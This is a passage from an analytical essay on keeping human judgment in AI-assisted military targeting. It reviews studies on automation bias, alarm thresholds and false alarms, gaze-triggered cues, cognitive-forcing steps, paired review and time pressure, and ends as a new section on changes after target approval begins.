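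She describes three ways this happens. People tend to reason automatically when they work with computers, and they attribute expertise to a machine whose workings they cannot see. AI systems also turn a situation into data, so they leave out anything that is hard to record as data, such as friendship, enmity or culture. And because military AI exists largely to speed things up, it creates a sense of urgency that favours acting over deliberating. By contrast, she says, an operator may know a human commander's background and prejudices well enough to suspect a bad order.

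The experiments support Schwarz's claim that displays influence reasoning, but they don't show that the influence always favours the machine. Wright's participants rejected more wrong suggestions when they could see the agent's reasons. Schwarz mentions a neural network that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background of the photographs, and the original study of that network found a similar effect. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained the network to make this mistake, to find out whether people would notice. Of 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, 10 trusted the network after seeing only its answers, and 3 trusted it after the researchers showed them which parts of each picture it had used.

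Other results support her view. The participants who received more detail about the age of information deferred to the agent more, and explanations made people more willing to accept a language model's wrong answers. The case of the Chinese ship is close to what she describes, because a machine's inference gained authority as it passed through an organisation that wanted to move fast. Designers cannot assume that a display containing only facts is neutral, because somebody chose those facts.

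Her argument also concerns whether a person who kills with such a system still feels responsible for the decision and still exercises moral judgment in making it. These experiments did not measure that, because they counted only correct routes, plans, identifications and prices. Accuracy scores would not reveal the change if an operator correctly rejected every mislabelled truck but, over several years, came to treat a proportionality judgment as one more field to fill in.

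Schwarz accepts that training and long experience with a particular system might overcome the tendency to defer to it, but she doubts that operators will get the chance, because frequent software updates keep changing the system they have learned to understand. An armed force could check this by testing operators on known errors before and after each update. Schwarz also says that to remain in charge of such decisions, a person would need to know the data, where it came from and how the software uses it, and would need enough time to think about the situation. A display can provide much of that knowledge but not the time, and operators need more time as the display shows them more.

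## Alerts that direct the operator's attention

The more evidence a display shows, the longer it takes to read, and an operator watching several drones cannot read all of it. Designers therefore add alerts to direct the operator's attention to something that needs judgment. For example, a second program might check each recommended target for signs of error and sound a tone when it finds one. For the truck beside the farm building, it might sound the tone when a new camera angle makes the supposed rockets look hollow. The operator could then concentrate on the doubtful recommendations, but several things have to go right before the tone leads to a better decision.

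### From detection to judgment

The checking program first has to detect the problem, which it cannot do if no camera covers the far side of the truck. It may also fail if its developers trained it on the same images as the program it checks, because both programs could then mistake irrigation pipes for rockets. The alert then goes off only if the evidence of a problem reaches a threshold set by the designers. If they set it too high, the alert misses real errors, and if they set it too low, it goes off constantly.

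The signal then has to reach the operator, who may miss a red box on one monitor while looking at another. Operators can hear a sound wherever they are looking, but they may confuse it with other sounds. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a paper on air traffic control, warns that controllers might start to disregard a system's alerts if a frequently false alarm sounds the same as the others.

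An alert that the operator notices interrupts whatever they were doing. The operator then has to find out which target the alert concerns and recall what they knew about it. This can use up much of a 20-second veto window before they have considered whether the target is legitimate.

Even a loud and accurate alert can fail at the last step, judgment, if the operator cancels it out of habit or explains it away. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe something similar at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979 in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*. A valve stuck open and the reactor lost coolant, setting off hundreds of alarms in a very short time. The operators concentrated on several wrong explanations and ignored some information that did not fit. Nothing in the control room indicated that the valve was open, and no instrument showed the level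 of coolant in the core, so the alarms did not include the facts the operators most needed.

### What the threshold trades away

An alert about a wrong recommendation is a hit, and an alert about a sound one is a false alarm. A wrong recommendation that triggers no alert is a miss. The table uses invented figures to show how the alert threshold affects all three when 50 of the software's 1,000 target recommendations are wrong.

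| | Lower threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations flagged | 90% | 70% |
| Sound recommendations flagged | 10% | 2% |
| Hits | 45 | 35 |
| False alarms | 95 | 19 |
| Misses | 5 | 15 |
| Alerts that are justified | 32% | 65% |
| Unflagged recommendations that are wrong | 5 of 860 | 15 of 946 |

The detector tells wrong recommendations from sound ones about equally well at both settings. The lower threshold misses 5 of the 50 wrong recommendations, compared with 15 at the higher threshold, but only about a third of its alerts are justified because sound recommendations greatly outnumber wrong ones. If better targeting software reduced the number of wrong recommendations to 10, the lower threshold would give 9 hits and 99 false alarms. Only 8 percent of its alerts would then be justified, so the alert would seem much worse to the operator even though the detector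 had not changed.

The comparison also depends on how many of the alerts operators examine. Suppose they always recognise an error when they examine it. If they examine every alert under the stricter threshold, they stop 35 wrong attacks. To stop more under the lower threshold, they would have to examine more than about 78 percent of its alerts, most of which are false.

### How false alarms lead to neglect

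In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) tested how people respond to unreliable alarms in four experiments with 256 students. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant, doing mental arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product. A red light meant a suspected fault and a green light meant none. The researchers varied the share of alarms that were true from 10 to 90 percent by changing how common faults were, without changing the detector.

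In the first experiment, participants had no way to check an alarm. By the second half, those whose alarms were true 10 percent of the time responded to about 16 percent of them, while those whose alarms were true at least 70 percent of the time responded to almost all. Of the 35 participants whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine in ten. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Ignoring alarms was often a rational way to earn points in this experiment, because a needless repair lost as many points as a missed fault. The consequences are very different when a missed error could kill a family, but an operator who cannot check alerts is no better able than the participants were to tell which are true.

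In the second experiment, participants could check an alarm against an image of the container, but this took about eight seconds, during which they could not do the arithmetic. Neglect almost disappeared. Even participants whose alarms were 90 percent false checked most of them, and they responded correctly to 98 percent. Participants whose alarms were true 70 percent of the time responded correctly to 82 percent, because they more often acted on alarms without checking. An operator who acted without checking on an alert about a doubtful target would hold fire, which usually protects civilians. Doing so would be much more dangerous if the alert reported an incoming attack.

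Almost doubling the time needed for each check made little difference in the third experiment. But when Manzey and colleagues gave participants an additional task in the fourth, those whose alarms were 90 percent false again ignored most of them, and 3 of the 12 ignored more than nine in ten. Giving operators a way to check alerts may therefore help least when they are overloaded.

Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) used the same simulated plant to compare thresholds directly, again without giving participants any way to check the alarms. With a low threshold, 43 percent of alarms were true, and most participants ignored some alarms. With a stricter threshold, 69 percent were true, and participants acted on nearly all alarms. Participants with the stricter alarm missed the fewest faults overall, because their greater willingness to respond more than made up for the additional faults the alarm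 missed.

An earlier experiment with student pilots suggests the opposite. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe had pilots keep a cursor on target while watching a small display for aircraft on a collision course. When the alert gave four false alarms for every miss, pilots complied with it less than when it gave equal numbers of each, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the cursor task.

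The pilots could check an alert by looking at the aircraft on the display, while Zirk and colleagues' participants had nothing to check against. This may explain the difference, although the experiments also differed in other ways. If so, an alert that opens the relevant video frame could have a lower threshold than one that only sounds a tone.

### Graded alerts

Some systems grade their alerts by how likely they are to be right, for example with an amber light for a possible error and a red one for a probable error. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, found that participants trusted graded alerts more than ordinary ones, complied with them more and performed better with them on both tasks. The best results came when participants could also check the alerts. Checking ordinary alerts made participants worse at their other task, but checking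 graded alerts did not, perhaps because they mainly checked the doubtful ones.

Adding more alert levels may not help much, because people tend to simplify them. Zirk and colleagues also tested an alarm with one silent level and three levels of alert, which were correct 18, 50 and 88 percent of the time. Of the 14 participants who used it, 10 ignored most of the lowest alerts, and about half acted on almost all of the middle ones. Many in effect used it as a simple alarm with a strict threshold. Participants with this system performed better than those with an ordinary low-threshold alarm but worse than those with a strict-threshold alarm.

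Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from adding a middle alert level. In their first experiment, it sped up pilots' responses when the cursor was easy to control but slowed them when it was hard to control. A busy operator may not have enough attention to interpret the extra level.

An alert's grade should reflect how serious the error would be as well as how likely it is. An 18 percent chance that a family is in the farmyard matters more than an 88 percent chance that the software has misspelled a road name. If a system colours alerts only by likelihood, operators may learn to ignore warnings like the one about the family.

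### The cost of an interruption

Each alert takes some of the operator's time and concentration, even when it is correct. In *Task Interruption*, Altmann and Trafton found that people took 3.8 seconds to restart a complex task after an interruption, compared with 1.9 seconds between actions without an interruption. The extra two seconds would matter in a short veto window. Even after making their first move, operators may still be unaware of what changed during the interruption.

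Investigating an alert usually takes longer than resuming the earlier task. If each investigation took 30 seconds, the operator in the invented case would spend 70 minutes on the 140 alerts under the lower threshold, or 27 minutes on the 54 under the stricter one. That would leave less time for other targets, including any on which the system has missed an error.

Trafton, Altmann and colleagues propose that people resume a task more easily if they use the interval between an alert and the interruption to prepare, as someone might note their place before answering a ringing phone. A targeting system could give this kind of advance notice when the matter can wait a few seconds, but advance notice would be a poor choice for a missile already in flight.

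Designers have also built displays to help people catch up after an interruption, with mixed results. The University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations* describes a simulated drone mission in which such an aid made recovery faster and more accurate. But *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption* reports that people took longer to resume when they used two other displays in a simulation of maritime decisions. One display gave an overview of events over time and the other listed changes, and both had improved situation awareness in earlier work. A returning operator has to read the extra display as well as everything else, so designers need to test these aids with interruptions.

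### Cues based on where the operator looks

An alert interrupts the operator needlessly if they have already seen the problem. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) tested a system that tracks a person's gaze and cues them only when they seem to have missed something. The 25 participants, who played mission commanders, were students recruited from officer training and a veterans' association. Their average age was 22, and six had no affiliation with any armed service.

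Each participant had to bring a political convoy safely through hostile territory. Three simulated operators flew drones that searched for missiles, and an air strike team could destroy the threats they found. The participant could stop the convoy, change its route, reassign drones or call on a surveillance aircraft, using information spread over three large screens and a tabletop display. An eye-tracker recorded where the participant looked on the main map screen. When an important change occurred, such as the loss of a drone or the convoy entering missile range, the system showed a message, changed a colour or flashed a red box only if the participant had not looked at the right area within three seconds.

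Each participant completed one run with cues and one without, in varying order. Twice in each run, the researchers took the participant away to do another task, then brought them back when the mission required a decision. Half of the mission score depended on the convoy's remaining health, 35 percent on the time taken and 15 percent on reporting air strikes that came too late.

Scores were significantly higher with the cues overall (p = 0.013), but only participants who did the run without cues first clearly improved with them. Those who started with the cues scored about the same in both runs. Practice alone does not easily explain this, because it should have raised the second group's scores in their second run, when they had no cues. Practice and cues may have helped about equally, so that the first group gained from both in its second run, while practice made up for the loss of the cues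 in the second group. The cues may instead mainly help people who already know the task, as Jei and colleagues suggest. Their design cannot separate these explanations.

The eye-tracking results are weak evidence of how the cues worked. With cues, participants spent less time looking at the bar that showed the convoy's health, a median of about 13 seconds instead of 19, and each look was slightly shorter. Jei and colleagues think the bar may have needed more watching without cues because the convoy was doing worse. If so, the change in gaze resulted from better performance rather than causing it. Time spent looking at the messages did not differ significantly, and neither did any measure for the timeline or the communication status. Of the 16 comparisons, two showed significant differences, and chance alone would produce about one.

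In interviews, 88 percent of participants said they had not noticed the cues. Jei and colleagues take this as a sign that the cues were unobtrusive and suggest that they may have worked unconsciously. Participants may also have read the messages without realising that their own gaze had triggered them. Two participants described seeing a message that a drone was lost and then deciding whether to send another.

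The experiment measured how the mission turned out, and did not directly measure whether participants judged better or noticed changes sooner. Some decisions after an interruption had one best answer, such as sending the convoy along a route the drones had already cleared, but the researchers did not report how often participants chose it. The cues made no significant difference to the time participants took to make their first decision after each interruption. The median for complex decisions was 7 seconds with cues and 11 without, and for simple ones it was 5 and 4. Participants could have scored higher just by learning sooner that the convoy was in danger and stopping it. The task also did not test whether cues help people recognise a wrongful attack, since the score included no penalty for harming civilians.

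Gaze is also an imperfect sign of awareness. An operator can look straight at a car entering the farmyard without noticing it, and the system would then withhold the cue because the operator's eyes were in the right place. The researchers had to discard two participants' runs with cues because they could not calibrate the eye-tracker properly. An armed force would need to know what such a system does when it loses track of an operator's eyes.

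### Attention without deliberation

An alert can make an operator look at the truck again without making them reconsider what it is. Manzey and colleagues' participants often acted on a reliable alarm without checking it, and they ignored many of the unreliable ones. An operator can do either from habit, and acknowledging an alert doesn't prove that they thought about it, just as approving a target doesn't. Some designs therefore require a written answer, which takes more effort than acknowledging the alert.

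An alert cannot prompt operators to deliberate about an error it fails to detect. Researchers distinguish compliance, responding when an alarm goes off, from reliance, carrying on when it does not. Wickens and Colcombe describe an alarm's silence as a signal that "all is well". False alarms mainly reduce compliance, while misses reduce reliance. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues found support for this distinction in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, which tracked people's gaze during simulated drone flights. Manzey and colleagues note that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance in some other experiments.

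In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, participants readily relied on the absence of an alert. They checked practically none of the green lights when 98 percent were correct. They checked about 40 percent when 93 percent were correct, but that share fell to about 9 percent with the additional task in the fourth experiment. In the invented targeting case, more than 98 percent of unflagged recommendations are sound under either threshold, so operators would probably check very few of them and let through most of the 5 or 15 unflagged errors.

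Silence may also mean that the program checked nothing, because the camera turned away or the program stopped working. Designers can mark checks that the program could not make, just as they can mark areas that no camera has searched, but they cannot mark a check that nobody thought of.

A weak alert system can therefore be worse than none. Suppose operators find 20 of the 50 wrong recommendations without alerts, but examine only the flagged ones when they have alerts. A system that flags 35 of the errors is an improvement, but one that flags 15 leads to 5 more wrongful attacks than having no alerts. A test that measures only how operators respond to alerts would not reveal this loss. Testers also need to include wrong recommendations that trigger no alert, and compare how many the operators catch with the system on and off.

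## Steps that make the operator stop and think

Alerts do not help an operator with errors that the checking program misses. Designers can catch some of these errors by adding friction, a step the operator must complete before each engagement, whether or not the software suspects a problem. This step takes time even when the target is correct, so it has to prevent enough mistakes to be worth the delay.

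### What each step requires

Friction can range from pressing a second button to writing an argument. The table lists six common steps, using the truck beside the farm building as the example.

| Step | What the operator has to do | How to complete it without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Press a second button to approve the attack | Press both buttons in one movement |
| Wait | Let 30 seconds pass before the approval button works | Look at something else |
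| Judge first | Record what the truck is before seeing the software's label | Guess, then switch to the label |
| Give a reason | Write down what shows that the truck carries rockets | Paste the same sentence every time |
| Answer an objection | Explain why the long objects are not irrigation pipes | Dismiss it with a stock phrase |
| Obtain agreement | Get a second person to agree that the attack is right | Ask someone who always agrees |

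Operators soon confirm targets out of habit because the same response is correct nearly every time. Suppose 98 of 100 proposed targets are sound. An operator who confirms all of them is right 98 times and may never hear about the other two. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar pattern among people who approve requests from AI agents. A red border or larger letters on the confirmation box might delay the habit, but the correct response would still be the same nearly every time. A confirmation should remain useful for longer if the correct response depends on the scene. For example, the operator might have to mark the launching frame on the image, and would discover a problem if they could not find one.

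Waiting gives operators time to think but doesn't make them think. The last four steps in the table are forms of cognitive forcing, friction that requires a mental act. Researchers often count waiting as cognitive forcing too, on the theory that people form their own view while they wait.

### The experiment with photographs of meals

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether cognitive forcing stops people from accepting wrong advice. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI advised them, and the researchers made its advice wrong about a quarter of the time.

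The experiment compared six designs, and each participant used up to two of them. One design had no AI. Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. The other three used forcing, where one made participants answer before seeing the suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

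When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, participants followed it 64 percent of the time with the ordinary designs and 48 percent with the forcing designs. Forcing also raised how often they found the right ingredient, from 8 percent to 27 percent. People without an AI found it 49 percent of the time on the same questions, so forcing undid slightly less than half of the loss of accuracy caused by the bad advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment cannot show whether a required judgment works better than a pause.

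Over all the questions, forcing made almost no difference. Participants found the right ingredient 57 percent of the time with it and 56 percent without. These averages imply that when the AI was right, participants did somewhat worse with forcing, at roughly 67 percent versus 72 percent. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing reduced reliance on correct advice. If the AI had been wrong only 5 percent of the time, forcing would have lowered overall accuracy from about 69 to 65 percent at the same rates. An armed force might still accept that loss, because rejecting a valid target is usually a less serious mistake than attacking a family.

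Participants rated the forcing designs about 0.3 points more complex on a five-point scale. They also rated them slightly lower on trust and preference, but chance could explain those differences. People who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong. A military that chose its targeting software based on operators' preferences could therefore choose the version that misled them most.

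Forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call "need for cognition", more than it helped others. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely correct answers from 2 to 11 percent among participants who scored high on this trait. Among the rest, the share rose from 3 to 6 percent, which may be chance. Both groups improved by a similar amount at finding the ingredient, so the difference appeared only in the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement.

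### Later successes and failures

The content of a forcing question seems to matter. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks and the drafts it produced. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered short questions about the plan's unstated assumptions. Another considered how the result would change if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental load. Doing both did not help further and may have done harm. Participants nevertheless found the "what if" questions more helpful.

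The US Navy's decision aid used the same idea when it listed what an officer would have to assume to conclude that an aircraft was hostile. For the truck, the equivalent question would be "What are you assuming about these four long objects?" A reviewed writing plan is very different from an attack, but the question takes seconds to read and directs the operator to the weakest part of the identification.

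Studies of medical decisions have had mixed results. *First Impressions* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, particularly among people low in need for cognition. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles that language models play in decisions, notes that forcing made automation bias worse in some studies.

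The failure on violence is the more relevant result for targeting, because both tasks involve judging whether a person is dangerous. A participant who stops to think about a meal can look at the photograph again and notice the rice, but someone predicting a stranger's future may find nothing new to consider while still seeing the AI's answer. If this explains the difference, making operators stop and think will help them identify vehicles more than judge intentions, unless they also get new evidence.

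Questions can also make people think without changing what they do. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), reflective questions prompted users to think more critically about an AI's suggestions, but users still tended to follow incorrect suggestions.

An operator can also become more cautious without becoming more discerning. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode an AI's advice in 30.5 percent of trials, and the advice was correct in about two-thirds of those trials. Changing how the interface presented the advice affected how often people followed it, but the researchers found no improvement in how well people told good advice from bad. The experiment did not test steps that force an operator to stop and think, but tests of those steps also need to distinguish caution from discernment. An operator who rejects half of all targets at random will reject about half of the wrongful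 ones, which would look like success in a test that contained only wrongful targets.

### Answering to others and working in pairs

People may check a machine more carefully if they expect to explain their decisions to someone. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with volunteers who used an imperfect automated aid in a simulated flight task. They found less automation bias among participants who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. It therefore matters what operators are accountable for, since having to justify each approval gives them a reason to check it, but having to explain a low number of approved targets gives them a reason to hurry.

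An earlier study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) suggests that accountability is harder to impose on professionals. Telling airline pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and made fewer errors. A box for typing a reason may therefore have little effect if nobody reads the reasons.

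Adding a second person did not reduce automation bias in a study by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (*Automation Bias and Errors*, 2000). Two-person crews were just as likely as individuals to miss problems that an automated aid failed to report, and to follow its instructions when other information contradicted them. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001) also found the bias in professional aircrews, and found that on-screen prompts to verify the automation had no effect.

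Two operators who look at the same recommendation can easily make the same mistake. Suppose each, working alone, would miss 20 percent of wrongful targets. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 4 percent, but if the second operator always follows the first, the pair still misses 20 percent. To get the full benefit, the second operator would have to judge the target without seeing the software's answer or the first operator's.

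Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, simulated a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case independently and, if they disagree, a second person decides. The simulation recombined judgments from ten existing datasets on subjects such as skin cancer and faked videos. The procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing one person the AI's advice.

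However, the procedure would be a poor rule for approving attacks. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected the AI's answer in only 47 percent of cases. People who were given the AI's advice kept their own correct answer in 80 percent of such cases. Using a tie-breaker was still more accurate overall, because the AI was usually right and the second person sided with its correct answers about twice as often as people who received them as advice. If targeting followed the same pattern, the tie-breaker would approve more than half of the wrongful attacks that the first operator had tried to stop.

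Requiring everyone to agree before an attack would preserve the first operator's objection, but it would also stop sound attacks. In Berger and colleagues' data, the person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. These included 21 percent of all cases in which the AI was right and 13 percent in which it was wrong. If the same proportions held for 100 attacks recommended by the AI, holding fire after every disagreement would prevent 13 wrongful attacks and 21 sound ones. Many commanders would accept that trade-off near a village but not when defending a ship. A force could also send disagreements to its most experienced people, since the tie-breaker's skill made a large difference in the simulation.

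### AI as devil's advocate

A junior officer may be reluctant to contradict a commander. The experiment in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) used a language model as devil's advocate in group decisions that included a junior member. One junior participant said it made them feel less alone in disagreeing. But participants described its effect on the decisions as subtle, and another thought it wasn't worth the extra mental effort if the outcome stayed the same. The researchers hypothesize that moderate challenge could improve decisions, while too much could overload a group and make it stop using the tool.

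*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) describes an experiment by Chiang and colleagues (2024) in which a language model played devil's advocate against either an AI's recommendation or the majority's opinion. They found some evidence that arguing against the recommendation helped groups rely on AI more appropriately.

An advocate that must object to every target doesn't show operators which ones are doubtful. If 5 of 100 proposed targets are wrong, 95 of its objections will concern sound ones, and operators may learn to ignore it as they do a false alarm. An objection such as "None of the six images shows a launching frame" gives the operator something to check, whereas "This may be a civilian vehicle" applies to almost any truck. A fluent model's objections might also persuade operators to reject sound targets as well as wrong ones, so a good test would compare how operators respond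 to objections about each.

*AI, Help Me Think* proposes that the AI build on the person's own reasoning instead. An operator might write that the truck carries rockets because it has four long cylinders and is near a known launch site. The software could then show how often farm trucks carry similar cylinders and when someone last confirmed the launch site. This would keep the operator involved in the reasoning, but the software would respond only to the reasons the operator had considered.

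### Friction under a time limit

Steps that force people to think take time, and hurried people may abandon them or do them badly. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues tested this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), using logic puzzles in which online participants chose medicines for sick aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, an inferior but acceptable one 20 percent, and a wrong one 20 percent. In the larger of two experiments, 316 people solved as many puzzles as they could in 20 minutes. Some had a 60-second timer for each puzzle that turned red when the time ran out, although they could continue. The table compares people who saw the AI's answer first with people who had to give their own answer first.

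| Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment | Followed inferior or wrong advice | Time per puzzle | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timer, AI's answer first | 41% | 76 seconds | 77% |
| No timer, own answer first | 36% | 79 seconds | 79% |
| Timer, AI's answer first | 59% | 41 seconds | 74% |
| Timer, own answer first | 44% | 55 seconds | 76% |

Without the timer, the differences between the two orders could be due to chance. Answering first mattered most with the timer, when people had the least time to spare. It significantly reduced reliance on poor advice, but it added 14 seconds per puzzle and did not significantly improve scores. At those speeds, a person would solve about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes if the AI's answer came first and 22 if they answered first.

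People who saw the AI's answer first followed poor advice significantly more often with the timer than without it. Shaw and Nave found no such increase in their experiment on chatbots. One possible reason is that some of the inferior medicines the AI suggested worked, so a hurried person could check the suggestion, find it acceptable and stop looking for a better one. A targeting operator could make a similar mistake by confirming that a vehicle is military without looking for a less harmful time to attack it.

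Swaroop and colleagues also found that some people consistently followed bad advice more than others, and that their behaviour in the first half of the session predicted their behaviour in the second. Among the half who followed bad advice most, answering before seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy on hard puzzles under time pressure from 55 to 70 percent. The others were about as accurate either way, and faster when they saw the AI's answer first. This suggests adding such steps only for the people and cases that need them. The analysis was exploratory, though, and a force would have to measure each operator's habits repeatedly, using targets for which it knew the correct answer.

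In the first experiment, participants who had worked with the timer kept their faster pace after the researchers removed it. An operator who has spent the morning defending a base against rockets might also hurry through slower decisions in the afternoon, so allowing more time for those decisions may not be enough.

In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), Rastogi and colleagues tested enforced waiting. They trained 47 online participants to predict whether students would pass a course, and told them that an AI's predictions were 85 percent accurate. Each case stayed on the screen for 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds, and participants could not move on early. In some cases, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction. Participants disagreed with these false predictions 48 percent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25. They disagreed with the other predictions only about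 10 percent of the time, however long they had, so the extra time did not make them more likely to disagree in general.

Rastogi and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to start from a suggested answer and adjust it too little. Adjusting takes time, so they propose allowing more time for cases where the AI's confidence is lower. Suppose an operator has ten minutes for 30 targets, an average of 20 seconds each. If the AI's confidence is low for 10 of them, the operator could spend 40 seconds on each of those and 10 seconds on each of the other 20.

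This method works only if the software's confidence is lower when it is more likely to be wrong, and if the operator judges doubtful cases better than the software does. The software could misidentify a truck disguised as a rocket carrier with high confidence, and the operator would then have the least time to catch the error. A force could reduce this danger by also giving operators extra time for a random sample of high-confidence cases and for any case in which many civilians could die.

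Designers could instead have operators work through every case alone and consult the AI only when unsure. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) simulates a person working this way. The results were encouraging, but the simulation did not account for the added workload. This approach also gives no protection when an operator is confident but wrong.

### When delay is worth its cost

A simple rule can help decide whether a review is worth the delay. Let p₀ be the probability of a wrongful engagement without the review and p₁ the probability with it. Let H be the harm such an engagement would do and C the cost of waiting. The review is worthwhile when

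(p₀ − p₁) × H > C.

Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that a review cuts the probability of a wrongful engagement from 5 to 2 percent. This is a reduction of 0.03, so the delay is worthwhile if a wrongful engagement does more than about 33 times as much harm as the delay. If operators complete the review out of habit and it cuts the probability only to 4.5 percent, a wrongful engagement has to do more than 200 times as much harm. Better software also raises the threshold. If it lowers the probability before review to 1 percent and the review still removes three-fifths of the errors, the threshold is about 167 times.

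Suppose a mistaken attack on the truck would kill six people, and a two-minute review cuts the probability of that mistake by 3 percentage points. The review prevents 0.18 deaths on average. But the truck might be a rocket carrier whose crew could fire during those two minutes and kill two people. If the chance of that is 5 percent, waiting adds 0.1 expected deaths and the review is worthwhile, but at 20 percent it adds 0.4 and the review is too slow.

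Besides prolonging any danger from the target, waiting may let it escape and delays attacks on other targets. A review may also lead the operator to reject sound attacks. The rule cannot make an unlawful attack lawful, and the presumption of civilian status applies however harmful the delay. The rule is useful for deciding how much checking to build into the routine.

Both sides of the inequality are hard to estimate in combat. Forces that seldom investigate their attacks do not know how often those attacks are wrongful. An exercise could measure the effect of a review, but to reliably detect a fall in wrongful attacks from 5 to 2 percent, it would need roughly 600 targets with the review and 600 without. It could use fewer if it included more wrongful targets than operators normally face. Operators in an exercise would also know that nobody could die. The harm from waiting depends on what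 an enemy would have done in the next minute, and usually nobody can know that. A frightened crew may also overestimate this harm, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did when an airliner approached.

Operators should not have to make this calculation during an attack. Engineers can measure how long each step takes and how many errors it catches. Before an operation, commanders can use those figures, with advice from lawyers and intelligence staff, to set the required steps for each kind of target. Governments have to decide how much risk their own forces should accept to protect civilians, because that is a moral and political choice. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, recommend matching human authority to risk, with AI acting only as a support tool in high-risk uses such as autonomous weapons. Firing at an incoming missile and firing at a parked truck would both count as high-risk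 uses, so a force would still need finer distinctions to decide how long each review should take.

### The objection that friction costs lives

Commanders have good reasons to want speed. An enemy launcher can fire before a review ends, and soldiers under attack may die while an operator types a justification. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes the US admiral Brad Cooper as saying that AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or even days, while people still make the final decisions. It also describes how a US Army corps used the Maven Smart System, a targeting system built by Palantir, to do with 20 people what had required 2,000 in 2003.

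Commanders can also use some of the time that software saves for review. If software cuts target preparation from two hours to one minute, adding a five-minute review still leaves the process 20 times faster than before. But commanders could instead use the time to hit more targets. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* criticises the US Air Force's emphasis on tempo and reports a goal of hitting 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, even the 14 extra seconds in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment would add almost four hours of work for every hour of operations, which would require more staff or fewer targets.

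Some deadlines are also less strict than they seem. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, imagines aircraft with only minutes of fuel left when an AI highlights a single building. Those aircraft must leave soon, but the building will probably still be there tomorrow. If the suspected danger is not urgent, a review requires only another flight. Delay could do much more harm if the people inside were about to launch an attack. Delay can also protect friendly forces, and it probably would have protected the British Tornado that the Patriot crew fired at.

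Operators will also find ways around steps that seem pointless. They may share a stock explanation, agree in advance to approve each other's targets, or use an emergency override for ordinary attacks. Stricter enforcement could just make the stock explanations longer. A force would probably do better to require fewer steps, concentrate them on attacks where a mistake would be most harmful, and provide an emergency override but review each use of it afterwards. It could also plant wrongful targets in exercises and remove any step that doesn't help operators catch them.

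In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) argues that the AI that speeds up targeting should also strengthen human oversight, and that allied governments should agree which judgments stay human before they fully integrate these systems. Summers explains that in British targeting, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. A lawful strike on a commander in a crowded district could still divide a coalition or lose the cooperation of local people who provide intelligence.

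An AI challenger could search for evidence that the target building has another use, and prompt the operator to consider which local groups the strike would turn against the force. People would still have to weigh the answers, and the second question is a matter of policy, with no correct answer against which to score the software. The challenger may also miss the same things as the system that proposed the target, and if it raises no objection, the operator may take that as a second opinion in favour of the attack. A force could reduce this risk by giving the challenger different data and having a separate team build it.

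## Detecting changes after a target has been approved

A careful review before approval protects people only while the reasons for the approval still hold. Hours or days can pass between approval and impact, and in that time a family may arrive at the target or an analyst may learn that a source was lying. The legal duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies once such a problem becomes apparent, but operators will notice few such problems if they regard the decision as finished and have moved on to the next target.

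### Changes in the world and changes in knowledge

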